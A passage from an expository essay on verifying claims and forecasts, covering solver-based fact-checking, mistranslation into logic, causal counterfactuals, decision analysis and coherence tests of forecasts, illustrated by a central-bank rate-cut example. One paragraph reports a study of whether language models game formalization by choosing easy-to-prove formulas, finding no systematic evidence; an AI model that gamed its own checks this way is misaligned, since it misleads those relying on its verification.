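The engine treats "no exception is known" as true if it cannot derive an exception, which is a closed-world assumption about exceptions. It concludes that the bank will cut rates. If someone then adds the fact that the currency has collapsed, and another rule counts this as an exception, the engine withdraws its conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added.

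Default reasoning suits legal texts, which often state a general rule and then its exceptions. Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code, uses a similar method. It is less suited to forecasting, because a pattern that held in seven cases out of ten leads to the same conclusion as one that held in 99 out of 100. Defaults can also conflict. Suppose a second default is that the bank doesn't change its rate just before an election, and an election is due in April. The engine then produces two sets of conclusions, one with a rate cut and one without, and somebody has to decide which default takes priority.

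Probabilistic logic gives each rule a weight instead. In a Markov logic network, a scenario that breaks a rule becomes less probable but not impossible. The probability of a scenario is

P(scenario) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all scenarios add up to 1. If a rule has weight w and its conditions hold, a scenario in which the bank cuts is e^w times as probable as an otherwise identical scenario in which it doesn't. To match the record of seven cuts and three non-cuts, e^w must equal 7/3, so w is about 0.85. The network then gives a cut a probability of 70%, the same figure that the developer used to choose the weight.

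Weights become more useful, and riskier, when several rules apply. Suppose the bank left its rate unchanged at 80% of the meetings held just before an election, so the election rule gives odds of 4 to 1 against a cut. Multiplying the odds from both rules gives 7 to 12 for a cut, a probability of 37%. This calculation assumes the rules are independent evidence. If the bank has never met just before an election while inflation was falling and unemployment rising, there are no past cases to check the 37% against.

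The weights can come from past frequencies, as here, or from an expert's judgment. Frequencies, like base rates, depend on the comparison class. Kekatos and colleagues also suggest taking weights from truth discovery, which estimates sources' reliability by comparing their reports. That would help a checker decide whether to believe a newspaper's account of the governor's speech, but a newspaper that reports speeches accurately may still predict rates poorly.

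A related method, probabilistic soft logic, uses Łukasiewicz logic to give statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Despite the method's name, a value of 0.7 is not automatically a 70% probability, and anyone who wants to interpret it that way should first test such values against outcomes.

### Why the guarantee stops at the formula

A solver's guarantee covers only the formula it receives, so if a claim is mistranslated into logic, the solver can produce a valid proof of a different claim. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because people are less sceptical of a proof than of a prediction without one.

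A solver's verdict often gives no sign that a rule was mistranslated. Suppose a model translates "more than 12 months" as "at least 12 months". Employees with 13 or 18 months' service are eligible under both versions. The versions differ only for an employee with exactly 12 months, who might be told in December that she will qualify in March, then find in March that she must wait until April. AWS's documentation words the policy both ways, as "more than 12 months" in one place and "1+ year" in another.

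*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 translations of 197 problems, each with a reference formula. In 260 cases, the translation gave the same verdict as the reference but had a different meaning. The researchers had not planted these errors, so such errors do occur in ordinary output. However, 260 in 950 is not a general error rate, because the set included only translations that ran and produced a definite verdict.

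Checking only whether the verdict matches cannot separate these translations from correct ones, so Singh and colleagues trained a language model to compare each formula with the original text. The chance that their model scores a correct translation above an incorrect one was 0.96, compared with 0.86 for a vote among five translations and 0.5 for guessing. Some test problems appeared in the model's training data, but leaving them out barely changed the result.

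Voting does worse because several models can make the same mistake. Amazon's service relies on agreement between translators, but when two AWS researchers, Acar and Goldweber (2026), had experts judge translations of 20 cloud-security requirements for *Safe Autoformalization*, majority vote chose an unsafe formula for five of them.

The alternative method orders the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. For the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated, a strict candidate might demand certificates from both sides and a signed token, while a loose one accepts any valid credential. The program starts with strict candidates that satisfy the requirement. At each step towards a looser candidate, a language model judges whether the additional cases it would allow still satisfy the requirement. Wrongly rejecting these cases leaves the formula stricter than necessary,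 and only wrongly accepting them can let a violation through. The method was safe in all 20 cases. In a larger test on 152 requirements, however, manual checks of suspicious cases found three unsafe formulas, and the unchecked cases may have included more.

The claim "you will be eligible in March" also has a stricter and a looser reading. It could mean "you will still work here full-time and you will be eligible", or only "you will be eligible if you still work here full-time". The policy proves the looser reading. If all three models use that reading, the confidence score is 1.0 and the result is "valid", although the employee may have understood the stricter one.

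Unstated assumptions are common in real documents. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled examples from a dataset of confidentiality agreements using strict logic. In 71 examples, a conclusion that the original annotators had accepted no longer followed from the text. In one, a clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it, and the conclusion was that the recipient could use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept this, but it assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

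A translator can supply the missing assumption, but it may also invent one. Wang and colleagues asked language models to write out the assumptions behind each contract, and some models added obligations that were not in the text. Even with a real solver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five models, got 25.5% of the final answers wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B, the worst, got 63.2% wrong. These errors include formulas that would not run and formulas that did not match the contract's meaning.

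When the models were also asked to work out the solver's answer themselves, Claude's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.0%. But all five models sometimes reported a definite conclusion where the solver, given the same formulas, found that nothing followed. This happened in 15% of cases for one model and over half for another. A model's answers can therefore become more accurate without being proofs, so a checker that claims to use a solver should run one.

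A model that writes both the formulas and the proof might also choose formulas that are easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that they did this systematically when they wrote both together. But an accidental mistranslation can also result in a valid proof of something other than the original claim.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a correct translation and a valid proof can leave readers with the wrong impression. For example, if every member of the central bank's committee favours a rate cut, it follows that some members do. But a reader told that "some members favour a rate cut" will probably infer that others oppose it and think a cut less likely than it is. Chan and colleagues suggest using language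 models to look for such misleading conclusions, because the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

### How well these checkers perform

An and colleagues tested Automated Reasoning checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, running each three times. They emphasise soundness, the share of all decisions in which the checker did not wrongly approve an answer, which was 99.4%. Even a checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The table gives the counts behind the 99.4% figure, along with results for LINC, an earlier solver-based system, and for a language model that judged the answers without a solver.

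| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Approvals that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's service, all three translations agreeing | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

With the default threshold, the service approved only 15% of the valid answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. The language model approved nearly four times as many valid answers, and its approvals were almost as reliable. But it also approved more wrong answers in total, which matters to a company that would rather refer a question to its staff than give a customer bad advice.

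Nobody had reviewed the rules in this test. In a smaller study of the airline's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The reviewers had used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

Financial statements suit solvers better, because accounting totals have fixed definitions. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker for numerical answers about company accounts. The checker takes figures from filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its meaning, period and unit. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, but never from the answer under test. For Apple's operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, it adds $34,550 million for research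 and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration. The solver accepts an answer within half a million dollars of the total, $62,151 million.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 92 of 600 questions incorrectly. (Kekatos and colleagues mistakenly describe all 600 answers as incorrect.) VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers, while the four comparison methods accepted between 6 and all 92. VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers and abstained on seven questions. With answers from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, whereas a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong.

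VeriFin's advantage almost disappeared with GPT-5.5, which gave only three wrong answers to the 600 questions. VeriFin and two of the comparison methods accepted none of the three, and the language model judge accepted one. The test also favoured VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from sums declared in company filings, and VeriFin takes formulas from those same declarations. On 403 questions from another dataset, VeriFin still accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it abstained on 20% to 38% of them, depending on which model had answered.

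Hao and Wu (2026), in *Extending First-Order Logic for Factual Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, built a dataset of 43,821 claims paired with formulas. They also added comparison and counting to the logic used for graph lookup, so a checker can test a claim such as "the bank cut its rate at least three times last year". Earlier methods did worse on such claims. A claim that the bank will cut its rate at least three times next year would have almost the same formula, but the graph would not yet contain any of next year's decisions to count.

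VeriFin's design handles that situation well because it accepts a figure only if the filing reports it for the period in question. It should therefore abstain on a forecast of Apple's expenses for a year that has not ended. But VeriFin has to read the period correctly, and it did not always do so. It rejected one correct answer about the 2025 financial year because it compared the answer with figures for 2026. If it made the reverse mistake, it would check a forecast against last year's accounts.

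## Claims about what would have happened and what should be done

Claim (c) is "Had the central bank cut its rate in June, unemployment would have fallen", and claim (d) is that cutting the rate now is the bank's best course. Both claims compare courses of action, and the bank can take only one. A checker therefore cannot settle them by waiting, as it could settle a claim about an unfinished year by waiting for that year's accounts.

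### What claim (c) means

A possible world is a complete way history could have gone. On the standard account, by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, claim (c) is true if unemployment falls in the possible worlds where the bank cut in June that are otherwise most like the actual one. These worlds depart from actual history no more than the June cut requires.

This leaves open which facts a checker should keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of an unstruck match. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and the room contained oxygen, but can't assume every other fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. For claim (c), the checker should keep inflation in May, which the June decision could not have affected, and discard the recorded unemployment rate for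 November, which the decision could have affected. The government's autumn budget is harder to classify, since ministers might have written a different one after a cut. A knowledge graph that stores all three facts as triples doesn't show which of them depended on the June decision.

Adding a detail to the condition can also reverse the answer. A match struck in a room without oxygen would not have lit. A June cut might have lowered unemployment, but might not have if a banking crisis had followed. A splitter that drops part of the condition can therefore turn a false counterfactual into a true one, or the reverse.

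Rule engines also have a problem with the word "if". On its simplest logical reading, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The bank did not cut in June, so a solver using this reading would prove both "if the bank cut in June, unemployment fell" and "if the bank cut in June, unemployment rose". A pair of sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what this reading misses. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" follows from the record that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" does not follow from it, and is probably false.

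### Recomputing November with a causal model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to calculate an answer to a counterfactual question from a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four parts: background variables that factors outside the model determine, variables inside the model, an equation for each variable inside it, and a probability distribution for the background variables. An invented model for claim (c) could have this equation:

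unemployment in November = 5.0 − 0.3 × cut + U

Here "cut" is 1 if the bank cut its rate in June and 0 if it did not. U is a background variable that stands for everything else that affects unemployment, such as foreign demand. In December, the store gives November's unemployment as 4.9%. Pearl's method then has three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions. The bank did not cut and unemployment was 4.9%, so U must be −0.1.
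2. Change the cause. Set "cut" to 1, and leave U and the equation as they were.
3. Recompute the outcome. Unemployment would have been 5.0 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 4.6%.

The evidence often fits several values of U. In that case, as *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the answer is a probability:

P(outcome would have been z, given the evidence) = the sum of P(U = u, given the evidence) over every u for which the changed model produces z

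The example also shows that claim (c) is ambiguous. "Would have fallen" could mean that unemployment would have been lower than it actually was, or that it would have been lower than in June. Suppose it was 4.7% in June. The recomputed 4.6% is below both the actual 4.9% and the June 4.7%, so both readings are true. In February, the statistics office revises the November figure to 5.1%. U is now 0.1 and the recomputed rate is 4.8%. This is still below the actual rate but above the June rate, so the first reading stays true and the second becomes false.

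Both results depend on the 0.3 in the equation, which cannot be obtained from any record of June. Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers according to what it takes to answer them. The table applies these layers to the central bank.

| Layer | Question | What an answer requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | How often has unemployment fallen after past cuts? | Records |
| Intervention | If the bank cuts in March, will unemployment fall? | An experiment, or records plus causal assumptions |
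| Counterfactual | The bank held in June and unemployment rose. Would it have fallen after a cut? | A structural causal model, or some known properties of one |

Records alone can mislead about the effect of an intervention. Central banks tend to cut interest rates when the economy is weakening, so unemployment may often rise after a cut even if the cut keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been. The last row concerns counterfactuals, which can be computed only from structural equations or their properties, according to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

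Questions about interventions usually look forward and counterfactual questions look back, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out. A conditional forecast such as "if the bank cuts in March, unemployment will fall" is easier to test than claim (c), because the bank might cut in March. A question's wording doesn't reliably show which layer it belongs to, though. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that a question phrased as a counterfactual is about an intervention if it has no hidden background conditions to infer, and that many earlier tests of language models are flawed because they ask such questions.

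### Two models that fit the same data

It might seem that enough data would eventually reveal the right causal model. A small example proves that it need not.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the bank cuts (X = 1) or holds (X = 0). A second, independent fair coin, U, stands for background conditions that nobody can measure. Y is 1 if unemployment falls and 0 otherwise. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X XOR U, which equals 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

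| X | U | Y in model A | Y in model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4, so an observer who sees only X and Y will find each of the four possible pairs a quarter of the time under either model. An experiment can't distinguish the models either, however many times researchers repeat it. Whether they force the bank to hold or to cut, unemployment falls half the time in both models, so the average effect of a cut is zero in each.

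Now suppose the bank held its rate and unemployment did not fall, so X = 0 and Y = 0. Both models imply U = 0. In model A, changing X to 1 gives Y = 0, so unemployment would not have fallen even with a cut, and claim (c) is false. In model B, the same change gives Y = 1, so claim (c) is true. The two models therefore give opposite answers about June even though they match on all the data.

Models A and B can fit the same data but disagree about whether a cut made a difference, because a cut never matters in model A, while in model B it helps in half of all cases and harms in the other half. Telling the models apart would require seeing the same June with and without a cut. Medicine has the same problem, and *Causal programming* (2018) notes that even a randomized trial may be insufficient because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

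The problem in the coin example is general. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models (in a technical sense of "almost all"), data from one layer cannot answer every question in the layers above. *WhatIf* (2026), on robots that must choose between actions, states that two models can predict the same results for every action and still differ on an action's effect in an individual case. Some scholars doubt that counterfactual questions are meaningful at all. Bareinboim and colleagues cite work by the statistician Philip Dawid as an example.

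Measuring a new variable can help distinguish the two models even when more of the same data would not. If U turned out to be whether commercial banks were willing to lend, researchers could record it and study cuts under each condition separately. Model A predicts that a cut has no effect under either condition, while Model B predicts that it lowers unemployment under one and raises it under the other.

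### Assumptions that permit an answer

When nobody can measure U, an answer has to come partly from assumptions. Some assumptions give a range. Let a be the probability that unemployment falls if the bank cuts, and b the probability that it falls if the bank holds. Suppose that an experiment has measured both and that a coin toss made the June decision. Given that the bank held and unemployment did not fall, the probability that a cut would have made it fall is

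at least max(0, a − b) / (1 − b), and at most min(a, 1 − b) / (1 − b)

In the coin example, a and b are both 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1, which excludes no possible value. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, the range is 0.71 to 1. Unemployment then falls in 80% of cases with a cut and 30% with a hold, so in at least 50% of cases it would fall with a cut but not with a hold. Those cases are all among the 70% in which unemployment would not fall with a hold, so the lower bound is 50/70, or 0.71.

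Under the stronger assumption that a cut never prevents a fall in unemployment that would have happened without it, the probability is exactly (a − b) / (1 − b). This is 0.71 in the second example and 0 in the coin example. The assumption rules out model B, in which a cut sometimes does harm. It would be false if experiments showed that unemployment fell less often after cuts than after holds. But no result of the coin experiment could confirm or refute it, and this assumption is the only reason to prefer model A.

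*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes this trade-off in general terms, with each higher layer needing strictly stronger assumptions or data, though a range may be available where an exact answer is not. The central bank's case is harder than either example because central banks don't set interest rates at random, so economists have to estimate a and b from history and make further assumptions about why the bank cut rates when it did.

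None of the usual three labels suits claim (c). "Supported" would hide the assumptions, and "not enough information" would suggest that a better search could find the answer. A checker could instead run the claim through several economic models and report each result, for example "lower by 0.3 points in one model and unchanged in another", along with the assumption that makes the results differ. It can also apply the usual labels to claims about whether the bank held rates in June and what studies have found about the average effect of rate cuts.

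### Language models on counterfactual questions

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 220 open questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single correct outcome, so the researchers graded the models' reasoning. GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of causes and effects and judged whether the answer clearly stated each causal link. It also scored each answer against criteria written for that question, including whether the answer kept to the premise and acknowledged uncertainty.

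GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0. All six models did worse at stating causal links on historical and social questions than on scientific and technical ones. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 57.4 on the former and 72.8 on the latter. Claim (c) is closer to the historical and social questions. A link counts if the answer states it clearly, even if it is false, so even a perfect score for links would not show that an answer is true. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, which may have helped that model.

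Questions about average effects can have right answers. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the findings of 40 published policy evaluations. One of these had found that fining parents who collected their children late from daycare made more of them late. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, and the best, GPT-5.2, was right 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 80.8% with a plain question to 57.1% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A model that reads market commentary before judging the effect of a rate cut could be misled in the same way. The studies measured average effects, so a model could get all 40 results right and still have no way to choose between models A and B for a particular June.

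Nobody can re-run history, so researchers use simulations to check claims about what would have happened. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FOCUS to improve counterfactual forecasting and tested its methods on complex simulations. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations. They copy a saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, and continue both versions. Each of nine language models forecast the changed game better, on average, when it was told about the change.

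These forecasts predict what follows the change, so they belong to Pearl's second layer. A simulator could also answer third-layer questions by recording its random draws, which serve as U, and reusing them after changing one past action, but no such recording exists for a real economy. Lee and colleagues also caution that skill in a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents may not carry over to the real world, where people adapt.

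### The parts of a strategic judgment

Claim (d), "Cutting the rate now is its best course", depends on several types of claim. The Stanford encyclopedia describes causal decision theory, a prominent theory of rational choice on which a person should choose the action that would be most likely to bring about good outcomes if they took it. On that theory, claim (d) compares one hypothetical future for each option. A checker can separate the parts as follows.

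| Part | Example | What bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present facts | Inflation is 2.1% and the rate is 4% | Records |
| Conditional forecasts | If the bank cuts, unemployment will fall within a year | Causal studies now; the outcome later, but only if the bank cuts |
| Other actors' responses | If the bank cuts, the government will restrain its spending | The government's aims, promises and past behaviour; the outcome later, if the bank cuts |
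| Values | Lower unemployment is worth slightly higher inflation | The bank's legal aims, and otherwise nothing in the store |

A checker can use records to establish the present facts and sometimes part of the values. If the law requires the bank to keep inflation near 2%, the checker can confirm that this is the bank's aim. But the law may not specify how much unemployment the bank should accept to reach it.

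Other actors' responses belong in a separate row because those actors have their own aims and may change their plans when the bank acts. Language models seem to handle this part poorly. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters reviewed the reasoning of leading AI forecasting systems and found that its main strategic failures were in judging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would follow through on stated plans.

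### When one probability decides the choice

Suppose the bank has only two options, cutting or holding, and a single score combines everything it cares about. Only the result of cutting depends on whether the government restrains its spending.

| | Government restrains spending | Government does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut | 10 | −6 |
| Hold | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability of restraint, the expected score from cutting is 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. This exceeds 2 only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6, for example, the expected score is 3.6, so cutting is the better option.

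A program can check this arithmetic, so it can confirm the claim "given these scores, cutting is better if restraint is more likely than not." Confirming this claim is more useful than giving a verdict on claim (d), because readers can see which forecast the advice depends on and where they might disagree.

They might disagree about values. An adviser who worries more about inflation could score a cut without restraint at −14 instead of −6. Cutting is then better only if p is above two-thirds. If both advisers think p is 0.6, they agree on every fact and forecast, but one should recommend a cut and the other a hold.

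The checker must also set p to the probability of restraint given a cut. A cut makes government borrowing cheaper, which may encourage ministers to spend. The chance of restraint might be 0.6 overall but only 0.4 if the bank cuts. The expected score from cutting would then be 16 × 0.4 − 6 = 0.4, and holding would be better. A checker that took p from a general forecast about the budget would support the wrong option.

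"Best" is also a stronger claim than "better than holding". Suppose the bank could make a smaller cut, which scores 7 with restraint and 0 without it. At p = 0.6 its expected score is 4.2, higher than for either the full cut or the hold. Claim (d) would then be false even though every comparison in the briefing was correct.

Comparing expected scores is one way to decide. A cautious committee might instead prefer the option with the best worst case. It would then choose to hold for any value of p, because holding never scores below 2 and cutting can score −6. The committee doesn't need to choose between these rules if one option is better whatever the government does. For example, if a cut without restraint scored 3 instead of −6, cutting would always beat holding, and a solver could prove that without any forecast.

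### Games with complete rules

In some games, one can prove that a move is best. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player should take one, which leaves three. Whether the opponent then takes one or two, the first player can take the rest and win. Taking two at the start would be a mistake, because the opponent could take the other two and win.

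The proof covers every possible reply, so it doesn't require predicting the opponent's moves. It works because the rules define every legal move, the aim is fixed and both players can see all the counters. Chess also has complete rules, but far too many positions for a program to examine them all, so a chess program usually chooses its opening move by estimate rather than proof.

The central bank has no complete list of possible moves. The government could restrain or increase its spending, replace the governor or call an election, and lenders, firms and foreign investors will also respond. The bank's own aims may be in dispute. A chain of reasoning about rate cuts can look just like the proof about the counters, but it covers only the responses its writer thought of.

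### What strategic logic can prove

Strategic logic extends this type of proof to models with several actors. The best-known version, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), expresses what a group of actors can bring about whatever everyone else does. The formula

⟨⟨bank⟩⟩ F (score ≥ 2)

means that the bank has a strategy that guarantees a score of at least 2 at some point. The names in the double brackets are the actors who work together, and F means "eventually". Given a full model, a program can look for such a strategy. Kekatos and colleagues explain that the result is either the strategy or a proof that none exists, although the computation can become extremely expensive. For the two-option example, the results would be:

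| Statement | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank can guarantee a score of at least 2 | True | It can hold |
| The bank can guarantee a score of 10 | False | The government can refuse to restrain its spending |
| The bank and the government together can guarantee 10 | True | The bank cuts and the government restrains its spending |

These results show what actors can force, not what they will do. The second row does not show that the bank should hold, because a government that is free to spend may still choose not to. This form of ATL contains no probabilities, so it cannot be used to determine whether p is above 0.5.

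As with any solver, the answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the model is accurate. If holding the rate could start a run on a commercial bank, with a score of −3, the first row would be false, but a program given the original model would still evaluate it as true.

Strategic logic is more promising where software enforces the rules. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking whether a given number of coordinated fake accounts could force a result on a social media platform no matter what honest users do. They found no work on fact-checking or disinformation that had tried this.

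### Why one outcome says little about a decision

Suppose that p really is 0.6 and the bank cuts. Cutting is the better choice, with an expected score of 3.6 against 2, but there is still a 40% chance that the government will not restrain its spending and the score will be −6. An adviser who recommended the cut without thinking about the government would have a 60% chance of appearing to be right.

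One outcome is weak evidence about the forecast too. Suppose an observer thinks the true probability of restraint is equally likely to have been 0.6, as the bank believed, or 0.4. Free spending then had a probability of 0.4 if the bank was right and 0.6 if it was wrong. If the government spends freely, the observer should raise the probability that the bank was wrong from 0.5 to 0.6. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) makes the same point about a general who gives a 70% chance of victory and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and scoring many such forecasts together helps to distinguish bad judgment from bad luck.

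Strategic judgments have a further difficulty that repetition doesn't remove. Even after a cut leads to a score of −6, the bank can call the cut a mistake only by comparing that score with the result of holding, which nobody observed. The table gives 2 for holding, but that figure came from the bank's own model. Assessing claim (d) after the event therefore requires another claim like (c).

### Scoring the judgments of analysts

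Intelligence reports contain the same mixture of claims as the briefing, and researchers have scored some of them. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 3,881 judgments from reports that a Canadian government unit wrote on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Of these judgments, 59.7% were unconditional forecasts, 15.0% were conditional forecasts, and 25.3% were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event.

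Only the unconditional forecasts received numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes also excluded forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes, and a few others, which left 1,514 to score, or 39% of all the judgments. Of these, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.074, where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The analysts were underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

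The study did not score judgments like claims (c) and (d), because it left out explanations and conditional forecasts and the analysts did not recommend policies. But it did score forecasts of other actors' decisions. In one example, an analyst gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. At least one part of a strategic judgment can therefore be scored like an ordinary forecast.

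In a reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned that good scores may reflect easy questions, just as weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01. They also noted that forecasters can defend a failed prediction by saying the event almost happened. If a forecaster gives a high probability to a deadly clash between China and Japan and none occurs, the forecaster may have a point, since one reckless junior officer could have caused one, but this defence is a counterfactual claim that no record can settle.

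Their other objection concerns values. The Brier score penalizes a forecaster equally for overestimating and underestimating the chance of an event, but the consequences are rarely equal. Tetlock and Mellers remark that an analyst whose only error was failing to predict World War III should not expect public praise. In the central bank's example, an error in p does harm only if it moves p across 0.5, and the amount of harm depends on the scores in the table, so an adviser with a better Brier score could still give worse advice.

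Later research partly answers the objection that the questions were easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 that it could code. Accuracy was again very good, and the forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments did as well as the rest. That would be surprising if the analysts had scored well because their topics were trivial. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and also found high accuracy and underconfidence. But they found that accuracy drops considerably if readers rely on their own interpretations of words such as "likely".

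Other officials have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* analyses more than 63,000 probability judgments by 1,894 national security officials from over forty countries in or allied with NATO. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. They were giving quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote reports that their managers reviewed. The contrast suggests that a forecaster's confidence is weak evidence of accuracy until someone has scored that forecaster under similar conditions.

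A central bank could start such a record by asking its advisers, before every meeting, for the probability that the government will restrain its spending if the bank cuts interest rates. After a few years it could score the forecasts from meetings that ended in a cut, but not the rest, because the condition they depended on was never met. If the bank cuts only when its advisers are optimistic, almost none of their pessimistic forecasts will be tested.

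## Testing forecasts against one another before the outcome is known

The central bank can find some errors in its advisers' forecasts before the outcomes are known by comparing the forecasts with one another. If an adviser gives a 50% chance that the bank will cut its rate in March and a 60% chance that it will not, at least one of those figures is wrong, whatever the bank does.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI models this way when nobody knows the right answers. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since a team can't win the tournament without doing so. They found that GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records sometimes got worse from one year to the next, although a record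 can only stay the same or improve. Such a contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one.

### Rules that related forecasts must obey

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The table gives four of these rules, with forecasts that break each one.

| Rule | Rate-cut example | Forecasts that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | The bank cuts in March; it does not | 0.5 and 0.6 |
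| Implication: if one event implies another, the second is at least as probable | A cut in March implies at least one cut by the end of June | 0.6 for March, 0.5 for the end of June |
| Conjunction: the probability of two events together must lie within the limits given earlier for joint probabilities | Inflation falls by February and the bank cuts in March | 0.7 for inflation, 0.6 for the cut, 0.2 for both (the minimum is 0.3) |
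| Conditional probability: the chance of one event, times the chance of a second if the first happens, equals the chance of both | Inflation falls; the bank cuts if inflation falls; both happen | 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 (the last should be 0.4) |

The rules also apply to forecasts that nobody will be able to score. An adviser might say that if the bank cuts, there is a 40% chance that the government will restrain its spending and a 70% chance that it will not. These two figures contradict each other even if the bank never cuts.

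The briefing from the first section gives no probabilities, only the claim that the bank "will cut the rate in March", so a checker would have to ask the language model for them. The checker would then be testing the model's answers rather than the briefing itself, and those answers may not reflect any stable view of the economy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their own tests in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

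### Measuring incoherence by a trader's profit

Forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.51 for its opposite are incoherent, but hardly worth reporting. A checker needs a measure of how serious a violation is, and the usual one is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In these bets, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A forecaster who gives 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite should be willing to buy both tickets for a total of 1.10. The trader who sells them will pay out 1, because exactly one of the two will happen, and so makes 0.10 either way.

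A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts are incoherent, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*. A search for guaranteed profits will therefore find every violation in the set, not just those of the four rules above.

At fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bets and make an unlimited profit, so the total would not measure anything. Andrews and Sarkar solve this by limiting the total amount bet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead let the price move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from an old value to a new one earns

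- ln(new / old) if the event happens
- ln((1 − new) / (1 − old)) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm. The trader wants to move the two prices to a coherent pair, such as 0.45 for a cut and 0.55 for no cut. Some pairs would earn more if the bank cuts and others more if it does not. The largest guaranteed profit comes from the pair that earns the same in both cases, which here is 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the bank cuts, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first ticket and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it does not, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

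For a forecast of a that an event will happen and b that it will not, the same reasoning gives

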